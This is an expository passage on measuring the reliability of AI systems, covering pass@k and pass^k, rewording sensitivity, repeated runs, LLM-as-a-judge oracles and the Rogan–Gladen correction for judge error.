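### pass@k and pass^k

When a system succeeds on a task only some of the time, evaluators can measure repeated runs in two ways. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 1, both equal the average pass rate.

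Suppose a system succeeds in c of m runs on a task. The standard estimates count the possible ways of picking k of those runs. If C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

For a benchmark, evaluators compute these for each task and take the average.

If a task has 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the runs. Only one pick contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. In 35 picks all three runs are successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. The same ten runs make the system look almost perfect by pass@3 and quite unreliable by pass^3. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 0.34 for pass^3, but that method gives too high an estimate on average, because chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out after cubing.

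Which measure matters depends on what happens after a failure. An airline's customer-service agent that has to handle every refund correctly needs a high pass^k. The pass@k measure suits tasks where someone can make several attempts and keep a good one, but this requires an oracle to identify the good one. On SWE-bench, the hidden tests do this. A developer with a new bug usually has no such tests yet, so may not know which of five patches to keep.

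DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent on the same measures.

These figures also show that chance affects some tasks more than others. DeepSWE-preview failed 47 percent of tasks in all five runs and solved 15.5 percent in all five. On the remaining 37 percent or so, the result depended on chance. If it had the same 34.4 percent probability of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 88 percent and its pass^5 only 0.5 percent.

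### What an all-green suite shows

Many teams won't release software until its test suite is green, meaning that every test passes. This rule works badly for a system whose results vary. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the system passes each one 99 percent of the time, independently. All 200 will pass in about 13 percent of runs (0.99^200), and the other 87 percent will contain at least one failure even though nothing has changed.

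The system would have to succeed on each case about 99.95 percent of the time for the whole suite to pass in 90 percent of runs. The blogger t0yv0 (2025) does the same calculation for 1,024 tests in *evals are not flaky tests* and finds that each test can fail only about once in 10,000 runs.

A passed test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at the 95 percent level. So 300 independent runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To support a rate below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. t0yv0 warns about engineers who say they tried something ten times and it looked fine, a result that is compatible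 with a system that fails a quarter of the time.

By this reasoning, if all 200 cases in the suite pass in one run, the average failure rate across those cases is at most about 1.5 percent. The run gives almost no information about any particular case, because each ran only once and a single success rules out only success rates below 5 percent. For isLeapYear, a single run established what the function would always do on 1900.

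The runs also have to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose a team runs 30 cases ten times each, and all 300 runs succeed. This supports an upper limit of about 1 percent on the average failure rate for those 30 cases. But if the system fails consistently on certain kinds of request, the team has had only 30 chances to come across one. For new cases of the same sort, 30 successes support a limit of about 10 percent.

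Retrying failed tests hides faults here, as it does with flaky tests. In t0yv0's example, a change to the prompt lowers a test's success rate from 90 to 50 percent, but the test still passes 87.5 percent of the time if it is allowed three attempts. The team has in effect switched from pass@1 to pass@3, though most users will get only one attempt. Retrying makes more sense when an ordinary flaky test fails because an outside service was briefly unavailable, since that variation is not part of the product.

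### Whether deterministic inference solves the problem

A model will produce the same text for the same input, at any temperature, if the software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and starts its random draws from the same seed. This would help developers reproduce and investigate failures, and one run would show what that version of the model will do with exactly that input every time.

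Even with a fixed seed, the score would still depend on luck. DeepSWE-preview might get 32 percent with one seed and 36 percent with another. Repeating a run with the same seed would give the same score, so it would not show how lucky that seed was. If a developer changed one word of the agent's instructions, the runs would unfold differently and the luck would change too. To find out whether the new wording was better, the developer would have to try many seeds, which brings back the variation that determinism removed. An agent's tools can also behave differently from run to run, for example because a web page has changed.

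A more basic problem is that users don't type exactly what is in the test. There is only one way to give isLeapYear the number 1900, but a person may ask a model whether 1900 was a leap year or whether February 1900 had 29 days, and will expect the answers to agree. Even a deterministic model, which answers each question the same way every time, may get one right and the other wrong.

In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM tried to measure how often this happens. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (factual questions) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). A language model reworded each problem in about 20 ways on average, for example by making it more polite, setting it in a farmer's market or turning it into a series of smaller questions. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer. Eight open models,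 with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then answered each original problem and its remaining rewordings once at temperature 0, and another model marked the answers.

Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the original GSM8K problems. It solved 99.2 percent of the problems in at least one wording but only 38.2 percent in every wording. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

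Like the all-green suite, Phi-4's 38.2 percent requires about 21 successes at once, so it doesn't mean that accuracy falls to 38 percent when someone rephrases a question. A model that was right 95.5 percent of the time on each wording, independently, would get all 21 right on about 38 percent of problems. The effect of a single rewording is easier to interpret. One chosen at random changed the result on roughly a fifth of all problems, or about 30 percent of those that changed between right and wrong at least once across all the rewordings (67.2 percent of the total). Splitting a problem into smaller questions made the models fail on 48.9 percent of the problems they had previously got right, but adding blank space did so on only 11.7 percent.

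Even these numbers are probably too high. Thakur and colleagues chose temperature 0 to exclude random variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still vary at that setting. Thakur and colleagues never repeated a question with the same wording, so they can't separate the effect of rewording from that of repetition. They also didn't have people check whether the rewordings preserved the meaning, and their list of changes includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity".

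The researchers' main example raises the same doubt. The original problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total. When given the reworded version, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, and the researchers counted this as wrong. They print the reworded problem with a gap in the middle, and the printed part contains questions but no measurements. If the missing part has none either, the oracle marked a correct answer as wrong. When the researchers used other models to write, check and mark the rewordings, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9 percent to between 34 and 36 percent. The ranking of the eight models by fragility hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

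Coding agents seem less sensitive to style. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A model rewrote the formal issue reports in the casual style that developers use with coding agents, while keeping all the information, and two people checked a sample of the rewrites. For the four models in this comparison, the new style changed the average pass rate by 0.0 points on bug fixes and by −1.8 points on feature requests, and none of the eight individual differences was statistically significant. The results may differ from IBM's because an agent can read the code to work out what an oddly worded request means. But an average can stay the same while individual tasks change in both directions, so these figures don't rule out the kind of change that Thakur and colleagues counted.

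The content of the request mattered more than its style. Kim and colleagues looked at 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88 percent contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7 percent of the benchmark tasks. When they cut the benchmark tasks down to match, the pass rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. On bug fixes, removing only the description of the desired behaviour lowered pass rates by 8.0 points. Shortening a request removes information, so it isn't a rewording. But many users type requests this short, and a pass on the full issue report is weak evidence that an agent would pass with the shorter request.

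### Whether stronger models vary less

There is good evidence that a better model can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that diagnose failures in large online services. In one case, a shopping site's cart produced errors because the inventory service had stopped accepting its calls, and the system had to name the inventory service as the cause. The researchers ran two kinds of agent three times on 90 such cases, with the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

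With Luna, the agents had mixed results on 32 to 36 percent of cases, solving them in some runs but not all. With Sol, they had mixed results on only 7 to 8 percent. The share of cases they solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, so most of Sol's advantage came from reliably solving cases that Luna could already solve occasionally. The agent Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 percent in its three runs with Luna, and between 86.7 and 87.8 percent in every run with Sol. Ninety cases is a small sample, and more than three runs would probably have turned up more cases with mixed results, but these limitations don't explain such a large difference between the two models.

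Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability had improved only slightly across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, even though accuracy had risen steadily. They defined twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in the conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety. An earlier version of the study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which its researchers sent to the US standards agency.

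The researchers used two benchmarks. The first was a 165-question subset of GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and the oracle compares the final state of the airline's database with the expected one. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

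If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The overall score is the average across tasks. On the 26 airline tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. By a rough calculation, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others in five to seven of the tasks.

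Five failures out of five also give a score of 1, so a weak model that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. It also helps reconcile their results with those of Bi and colleagues. A model tends to vary most on tasks it solves about half the time. As models improve, some tasks move from certain failure into this range, while others move out of it towards certain success. Sol was already close to certain success on most of the 90 cases. On harder tasks, a stronger model may well vary as much as its predecessor.

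Rabanser and colleagues also tested rewording, with five versions of each task that imitated hurried typing. Their score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A perfect score means that average accuracy did not fall, though the agent may still have given different results for different wordings. Most recent models scored well on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 got a perfect 1.000. On GAIA, several models were considerably less accurate on the reworded tasks. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas misreading a GAIA question can send an agent off on an entirely different web search.

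The comment to the standards agency explains why consistency matters even when two systems have the same accuracy. If one system always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn not to give it those tasks. Users of the other system can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time.

### How much repetition can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that when results vary between runs, averaging repeated runs of each problem improves the score's precision less than one might expect. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's own tests graded the resulting 15,840 runs.

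A score varies for two reasons. The model may do better or worse on the day, and a different selection of problems might have been easier or harder. Let p_i be the model's chance of solving problem i. Write σ_b² for the variance of these chances between problems, and μ_w for the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures the variation between runs on the same problem. With N problems and R runs on each, the variance of the score is

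(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N.

More runs reduce only the second term. Compared with a single run per problem, infinitely many runs would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + μ_w / σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. The median ceiling was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71. A confidence interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent at most. Repetition helps so little because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 percent of the problems, and repeating those problems achieved nothing.

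These were single answers at a temperature of 0.3, and agents might vary more. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues can be used to check this, because the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs limits the possible values of μ_w. The ceiling is between about 1.3 and 1.5 for Devstral-2 with nano-agent, and between 1.5 and 1.8 for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. Even for the less consistent agent, unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval by no more than about 25 percent. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives a similar result. In four collections of coding-agent runs, the intraclass correlation (the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks) was at least 0.71. The ceiling is 1 divided by this share, so it was at most about 1.4.

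All this applies to estimates of how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. When the goal is to estimate its average on the benchmark's own problems, the selection of problems is not a source of error, and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that these are different goals and that no number of runs can reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

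Evaluators who ignore the distinction can make the interval too narrow or too wide. A common shortcut is to treat 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this shortcut made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

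A team that wants a more precise estimate of performance on new problems should therefore mostly add problems instead of runs. It still has to repeat runs to find out which problems a model solves every time and which it solves only sometimes. About a fifth of the LeetCode problems had mixed results across five runs, and a single run would have recorded each of those as either a pass or a failure.

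## How a model's judgment replaces the expected output

The coding benchmarks, like ordinary software tests, use a program to compare each result with a fixed expected value. In many other evaluations, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the output is acceptable.

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's AI support assistant how long she has to return a jacket. The assistant replies, "You can return it within 60 days of delivery." Under the shop's policy, she has 30 days and must pay the postage. The reply should fail the evaluation, but whether it does depends on what the shop uses as its oracle.

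### Why the expected output had to go

The shop could write down the expected output "You can return it within 30 days of delivery" and fail any reply that differs from it. This string match catches the error, but it also fails almost every correct reply, such as "Sure, just send it back within 30 days of getting it", because an assistant that samples its words rarely produces that exact sentence.

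Looser matching has the opposite problem of passing wrong replies. For example, a search for "30 days" would pass "The limit used to be 30 days, but now it's 60". Counting shared words is even worse, because a wrong reply can share eight of its nine words with the expected output while a correct paraphrase shares only five. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed the standard measures of textual similarity as ineffective for open-ended questions. Longer answers, such as those in law exams, raise the same difficulty. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, uses model judges because two adequate answers may differ substantially in wording.

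*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for AI agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". There is a range of acceptable replies, and it can depend on who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question.

Code can still check parts of the output against expected values. *Your mental model for AI testing*, from Chrome for Developers, describes an application that invents a motto and a colour palette for a brand. Ordinary code checks that the motto is short enough and that the colours have enough contrast. A judge assesses more subjective qualities, such as whether the motto and colours suit the brand and its audience, and whether the motto is toxic. The shop could likewise make its assistant enter the number of days in a separate field, which code could compare with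 30. But that check would not cover the sentence the customer reads, which might still say 60.

### Judging one answer or comparing two

Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and were the first to study it systematically, though they credit their own earlier blog post and several other papers with trying it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and role-play. No list of expected outputs could cover the acceptable answers to a question like the one that asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

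A pointwise judge gives one answer a score or a verdict. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging can detect smaller differences. Chrome for Developers gives the example of two mottos for a friendly café, "Come get coffee" and "Your morning smile in a cup". Both pass on their own, although the second is clearly better. But pairwise judging can require many comparisons, since 20 systems form 190 pairs.

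A pairwise win also doesn't mean an answer is acceptable. If one version of the shop's assistant promises 60 days and another promises 90, one of them may well win even if both are wrong. Pairwise judging suits choosing between two versions, but deciding whether either is good enough requires a pointwise verdict.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's judgments matched people's by collecting about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with them 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (81 percent). These figures exclude ties, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties included, the rates were 66 and 63 percent. GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. In a separate test on deliberately similar answers, its verdict stayed the same after a swap only 65 percent of the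 time.

The voters said which answer they preferred, so high agreement with them doesn't establish that the judge can recognise a correct one. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a simple predictor that uses only the surface form of the answers reproduces 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including an elementary problem it could solve when asked separately. When it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference, it did so in only 3 of 20. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still do better with something to compare the answer with.

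### Four oracles for the same reply

The shop can give its judge a reference answer, such as the expected output above, or the return policy and a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Suppose the rubric requires the reply to state the right return period and promise nothing that the policy doesn't offer. The table shows how each oracle would treat three replies if the judge made no mistakes with the information it had.

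| Oracle | "60 days" (wrong) | "30 days", reworded (correct) | "30 days, and we pay the postage" (wrong) | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Fail | Fail | Fail | The reply is the approved sentence |
| Judge with the reference answer | Fail | Pass | No basis to decide | The reply agrees with the reference answer |
| Judge with the policy and the rubric | Fail | Pass | Fail | The reply meets these criteria under this policy |
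| Judge with neither | No basis to decide | No basis to decide | No basis to decide | The reply looks like a good answer |

The reference answer gives the number of days but doesn't mention postage. A judge might pass or fail the promise of free postage, since the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given only reference answers wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the references were incomplete.

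How much a reference helps depends on how many answers can be correct. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judge different information and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items it flags and the share of good items it does not flag. Random guessing would score 50 percent. On questions with a single correct answer, the judge scored 92 percent with the reference answer, 85 percent with the source material and 65 percent with neither.

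The reference did not help the judge evaluate news summaries. The judge scored 77 percent with the original article, 55 percent with a good human-written summary as the reference, and 57 percent with neither. An accurate summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, but the judge treated those facts as errors and flagged 85 percent of the correct sentences. Adding the reference to the article lowered the score from 77 to 62 percent. Although this result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, it suggests that the shop can rely on a reference answer for "How many days do I have?" but not for "How do returns work?"

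A judge may also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade strictly by the reference they received. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent, so the problem may matter less with recent judges. A judge is also unlikely to have learned a small shop's return policy in training, though it might have learned the old terms of a famous retailer that has just changed them.

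Of the judges in the table, only the one with both the policy and the rubric can catch the postage error. Kumar and colleagues varied the two kinds of document separately on 166 answers. The source text accounted for the whole increase in errors found, and stating the requirements removed the most false alarms. They identified this difference after seeing the results, and the prediction they had made beforehand failed, so the difference needs confirmation.

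This judge can also miss failures. As *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out, an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric. The blog post *Not all judges are equal* gives an example in which a judge had guidelines to check for false claims about a certain subject. The response discussed something else. The judge noted that the response didn't address the question, but passed it because it contained no claims about the subject. If the shop's rubric prohibited only false promises about returns, a reply about gift cards would pass in the same way. If the policy document is out of date, the judge will grade replies against the old policy.

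A judge with neither document can still check that the reply is polite, on topic and consistent with itself. It can't check the 60-day figure, because plenty of shops do allow 60 days. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference can grade an answer only by solving the task itself. Here, solving the task requires a document the judge hasn't seen. The judge might fail the reply anyway because 30 days is more common, but it would then also fail the same reply at a shop that offers 60. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a reply for the wrong reason.

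Kumar and colleagues found a real case similar to the shop's. Someone asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give one. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it.

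### Where a verdict gets its authority

All three judges in the table could be the same model, but they differ in what the shop could point to if someone disputed a verdict. Mughal and Bilal call this the source of the verdict's authority and distinguish it from the mechanism, which is how the pass or fail is computed. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" refers only to a mechanism. The string match and the judge with the reference answer use different mechanisms but have the same source of authority, the reference answer.

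Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote a test oracle or acted as one. They sorted the studies into seven sources of authority:

- Specification-derived (35 studies): a description of what the program should do, such as its requirements or documentation.
- Implementation-derived (17): the current code or its existing tests. An oracle of this kind can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there.
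- Model-parametric (17): what the model learned in training, with nothing external to consult.
- Human-elicited (7): criteria or a decision that a person supplies for the occasion.
- Reference-differential (5): a separate program that should give the same output.
- Regression-from-prior-version (2): an earlier version of the same program.
- Implicit-intrinsic (0): signs of failure that need no further explanation, such as a crash. Four studies used these as a secondary source.

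The shop's return policy is a specification because it is a lasting description of how returns should work. A rubric that a manager writes for a single evaluation is human-elicited under the review's rules. The judge with both documents therefore has two sources of authority. The shop can show the assistant's developers the policy if they dispute the failure over 60 days, but it can only cite the manager's opinion if they dispute a failure for an unfriendly tone. The judge with neither document is model-parametric, so the shop would have no independent source to show them.

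In 42 of the 83 studies, or just over half, the oracle reached a verdict without a specification. Seventeen of those 42 relied instead on existing code or tests, and 14 on the model's own knowledge. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their search missed about four eligible studies, which would be enough to reverse the majority.

Their figures do support the claim that readers can't tell from the label "LLM-as-a-judge" what the model's judgment is based on. Of the 22 studies that used a model as a judge in some way, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification and three on criteria from people.

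The review covers models that test software and excludes tests of language models themselves, so applying it to the shop's assistant is an inference. The distinction should carry over, because people can ask what a verdict is based on when testing any kind of system, but the proportions may differ. The review also did not measure which sources give more accurate verdicts. It ranks them on conceptual grounds and acknowledges that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested second program. Kumar and colleagues came closer to measuring this, because their experiments kept the judge the same and changed only the information available to it.

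### When the evidence does not reach the judge

A policy helps only if the judge receives it. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which most of the evidence did not reach the judge. The judge had to decide whether individual steps taken by AI agents were mistakes. A program converted the record of each run into text, keeping the written messages and the tools' results but omitting the tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent might look up an order or issue a refund. Because agents often act without writing a message, 53 of the 60 steps that the judge had to assess were blank.

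Each file still matched its recorded hash, a fingerprint that changes when the contents change. This showed only that the file had not changed since the program wrote it, with the tool calls already missing. The researchers also had two separately written programs to check the data. Both approved the real files, but both also accepted a planted fault, a tool result that belonged to no tool call. Because the two programs followed the same written plan, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, as with Weyuker's two versions of a program.

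Xia and colleagues asked five judges about each blank step twice, showing them the conversation up to that step and allowing "cannot decide" as an answer. The agent had made an error in 26 of the blank steps. Claude Opus 5 declined to decide both times on all 26, while each of the other four judges both times judged between 7 and 20 of them to be mistakes. Those four also both times judged between 7 and 22 of the 27 blank steps where the agent had acted correctly to be mistakes.

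Restoring the tool calls throughout the text raised the number of errors that Opus 5 flagged from 2 to 20 out of 30. It also reduced the number of correct steps that GPT-5.6 Luna flagged from 23 to 7 out of 30.

Opus 5 was right to abstain, but the evaluation had no category for defective input and counted its abstentions as if it had found no error. This distorted a comparison between judges that were given the rest of the run and judges that were not. Having the rest appeared to add 13 more flags on errors than on correct steps, but with the tool calls restored, the difference was only 2. The shop could make the same mistake by counting only explicit failures. If its software then failed to attach the policy, the 60-day reply would pass even if the judge answered that it could not tell.

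Xia and colleagues studied one pipeline, which they chose because they had already found the fault, so their results don't show how common such faults are. But others have also seen judges give verdicts without evidence. In pilot experiments for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the main judge sometimes gave credit for empty outputs and for runs that lacked the required files.

Missing evidence does further harm when a system acts on the judge's feedback. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, language models revised their own answers to meet requirements such as a particular format. The original answers met 84 percent of the requirements. After one round of feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised answers met 70 percent. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, their answers met 87 percent.

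As a remedy, Xia and colleagues propose testing the evaluation software itself. One of their tests puts an action only in the structured field and checks that it appears in the judge's input. Others make an earlier check fail, or change a file after the last check, and then replace the judge with a small program that records what it receives. The shop could similarly check that the exact text reaching the judge includes the policy.

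The judge could also fetch the evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that retrieve documents, inspect files or delegate part of the checking before reaching a verdict. Such a judge might find the return policy even if nobody had attached it, but the shop would then need to make sure the judge had found the current version.

### When a model writes the expected output

The shop may want to test hundreds of questions, and writing a reference answer for each takes time, so it might have a model write them. The model would probably get the return period right if it were given the policy, but otherwise it might well write 60 days. The judge would then pass the wrong reply and fail the correct one, just as the tester who misremembered the leap-year rule would fail a correct function.

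Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how often two small models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, wrote the right expected output for programming problems. Given a problem with up to three examples, each model wrote new test inputs and the outputs it expected. The researchers ran the inputs through a panel of programs that a programming site had accepted as correct, and considered only the inputs for which every program gave the same output. The models' expected outputs matched the panel's in 28 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. Each request produced up to three tests, and the panel's outputs confirmed all of them in only 2.5 to 11.5 percent of requests.

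Larger models would surely do better, and these two might too if they could run code. The panel can also be wrong, because accepted programs can share a mistake. But with agreement rates this low, most of the small models' test suites almost certainly contained at least one wrong expected value.

Running a single accepted program to get the expected output avoids the model's calculation errors, but the program may return an output even for an input that the problem doesn't allow. Other programs may return a different output, and the test will then appear to have caught a bug. Liang and colleagues tried altering existing test inputs to find more faulty programs. With one accepted program as the oracle, the method seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 11 to 13 percentage points. After they removed every test on which the other accepted programs failed or disagreed, the change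 was between −1.5 and +2.2 points.

Researchers also use models to write deliberately wrong answers, to test whether judges can spot them. In a study described in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), one judge picked the correct answer 96 percent of the time in English but only 64 percent in Turkish. The gap came from a limit of five tokens, intended for the judges' one-letter verdicts, which had also cut off the wrong answers that one model wrote in Turkish. Before Ballı found this error, the gap had persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, and a further experiment had seemed to support another explanation. The gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit.

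If the wrong answers had been made by changing a number in a correct answer, a simple program could have confirmed that each pair differed. Ballı built a small set this way, deliberately left some answers unchanged, and found that a string comparison identified every unchanged answer. Free-form wrong answers have no such check. Ballı found the fault only by reading the generated text, and recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any statistics.

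## What a judge's errors do to a pass rate, and how to correct for them

Suppose the shop runs the assistant on 1,000 customer questions and gives its judge both the return policy and the rubric. The judge passes 800 of the replies, a pass rate of 80 percent. But even with both documents, a judge sometimes passes a wrong reply or fails a correct one, so the assistant's true accuracy may be higher or lower than 80 percent. If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true accuracy from the pass rate.

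### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect outputs it fails. To estimate them, the shop needs a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. This method treats the people's labels as correct, so a correction can bring the pass rate closer only to the one those people would have given.

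Say the shop's staff have collected 100 correct replies and 100 wrong ones. The judge passes 95 of the correct replies and fails 70 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70.

The judge grades 165 of these 200 replies correctly, or 82.5 percent, but that figure depends on how many of the replies are correct. If 190 were correct and 10 were wrong, the same judge would grade about 94 percent of them correctly.

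Researchers have measured specificities far below 0.70. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that language models judging feedback on high-school students' Python programs recognised more than 96 percent of valid outputs but less than 25 percent of invalid ones.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true accuracy, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. A share θ of the replies are correct, and the judge passes a share q1 of those. The remaining 1 − θ are wrong, and the judge passes a share 1 − q0 of those. The expected pass rate is therefore

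p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

For the shop, θ is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77 percent. The 1,000 replies probably divide roughly like this:

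| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Wrong replies | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 69 of the 800 replies that passed are wrong, and about 38 of the 200 that failed are correct. The correction doesn't show which ones, so if the shop wants to find the wrong replies that passed, somebody still has to read the passes.

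### Where the uncertainty comes from

For the raw pass rate of 80 percent, the standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 77.5 to 82.5 percent. The corrected estimate of 76.9 percent lies just outside it. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a judge similar to the shop's, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

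An interval for the corrected estimate has to allow for the fact that the shop doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly. If n is the number of test replies, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of correct and wrong replies in the calibration set, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets have these values for the shop:

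| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 test replies | 0.00016 | 29% |
| Specificity, from 100 wrong replies | 0.00011 | 20% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct replies | 0.00028 | 51% |

They add up to 0.00055. Dividing by 0.65² gives 0.0013, and 1.96 times the square root of that is about 0.07. The corrected accuracy is 77 percent, plus or minus 7 points. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments for limited sample size, which change the interval to about 70 to 85 percent.

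Sensitivity contributes more uncertainty than specificity, even though the shop knows the sensitivity to within about 4 points and the specificity only to within 9. This is because an error in the estimated sensitivity affects the calculation for all the correct replies, which are 77 percent of the total, while an error in the specificity affects only the other 23 percent.

Dividing by 0.65 also widens the interval from ±2.5 points to ±3.8, even if the shop knows both error rates exactly. The judge's errors shrink the measured difference between correct and wrong replies, and the division that restores it also magnifies the random variation.

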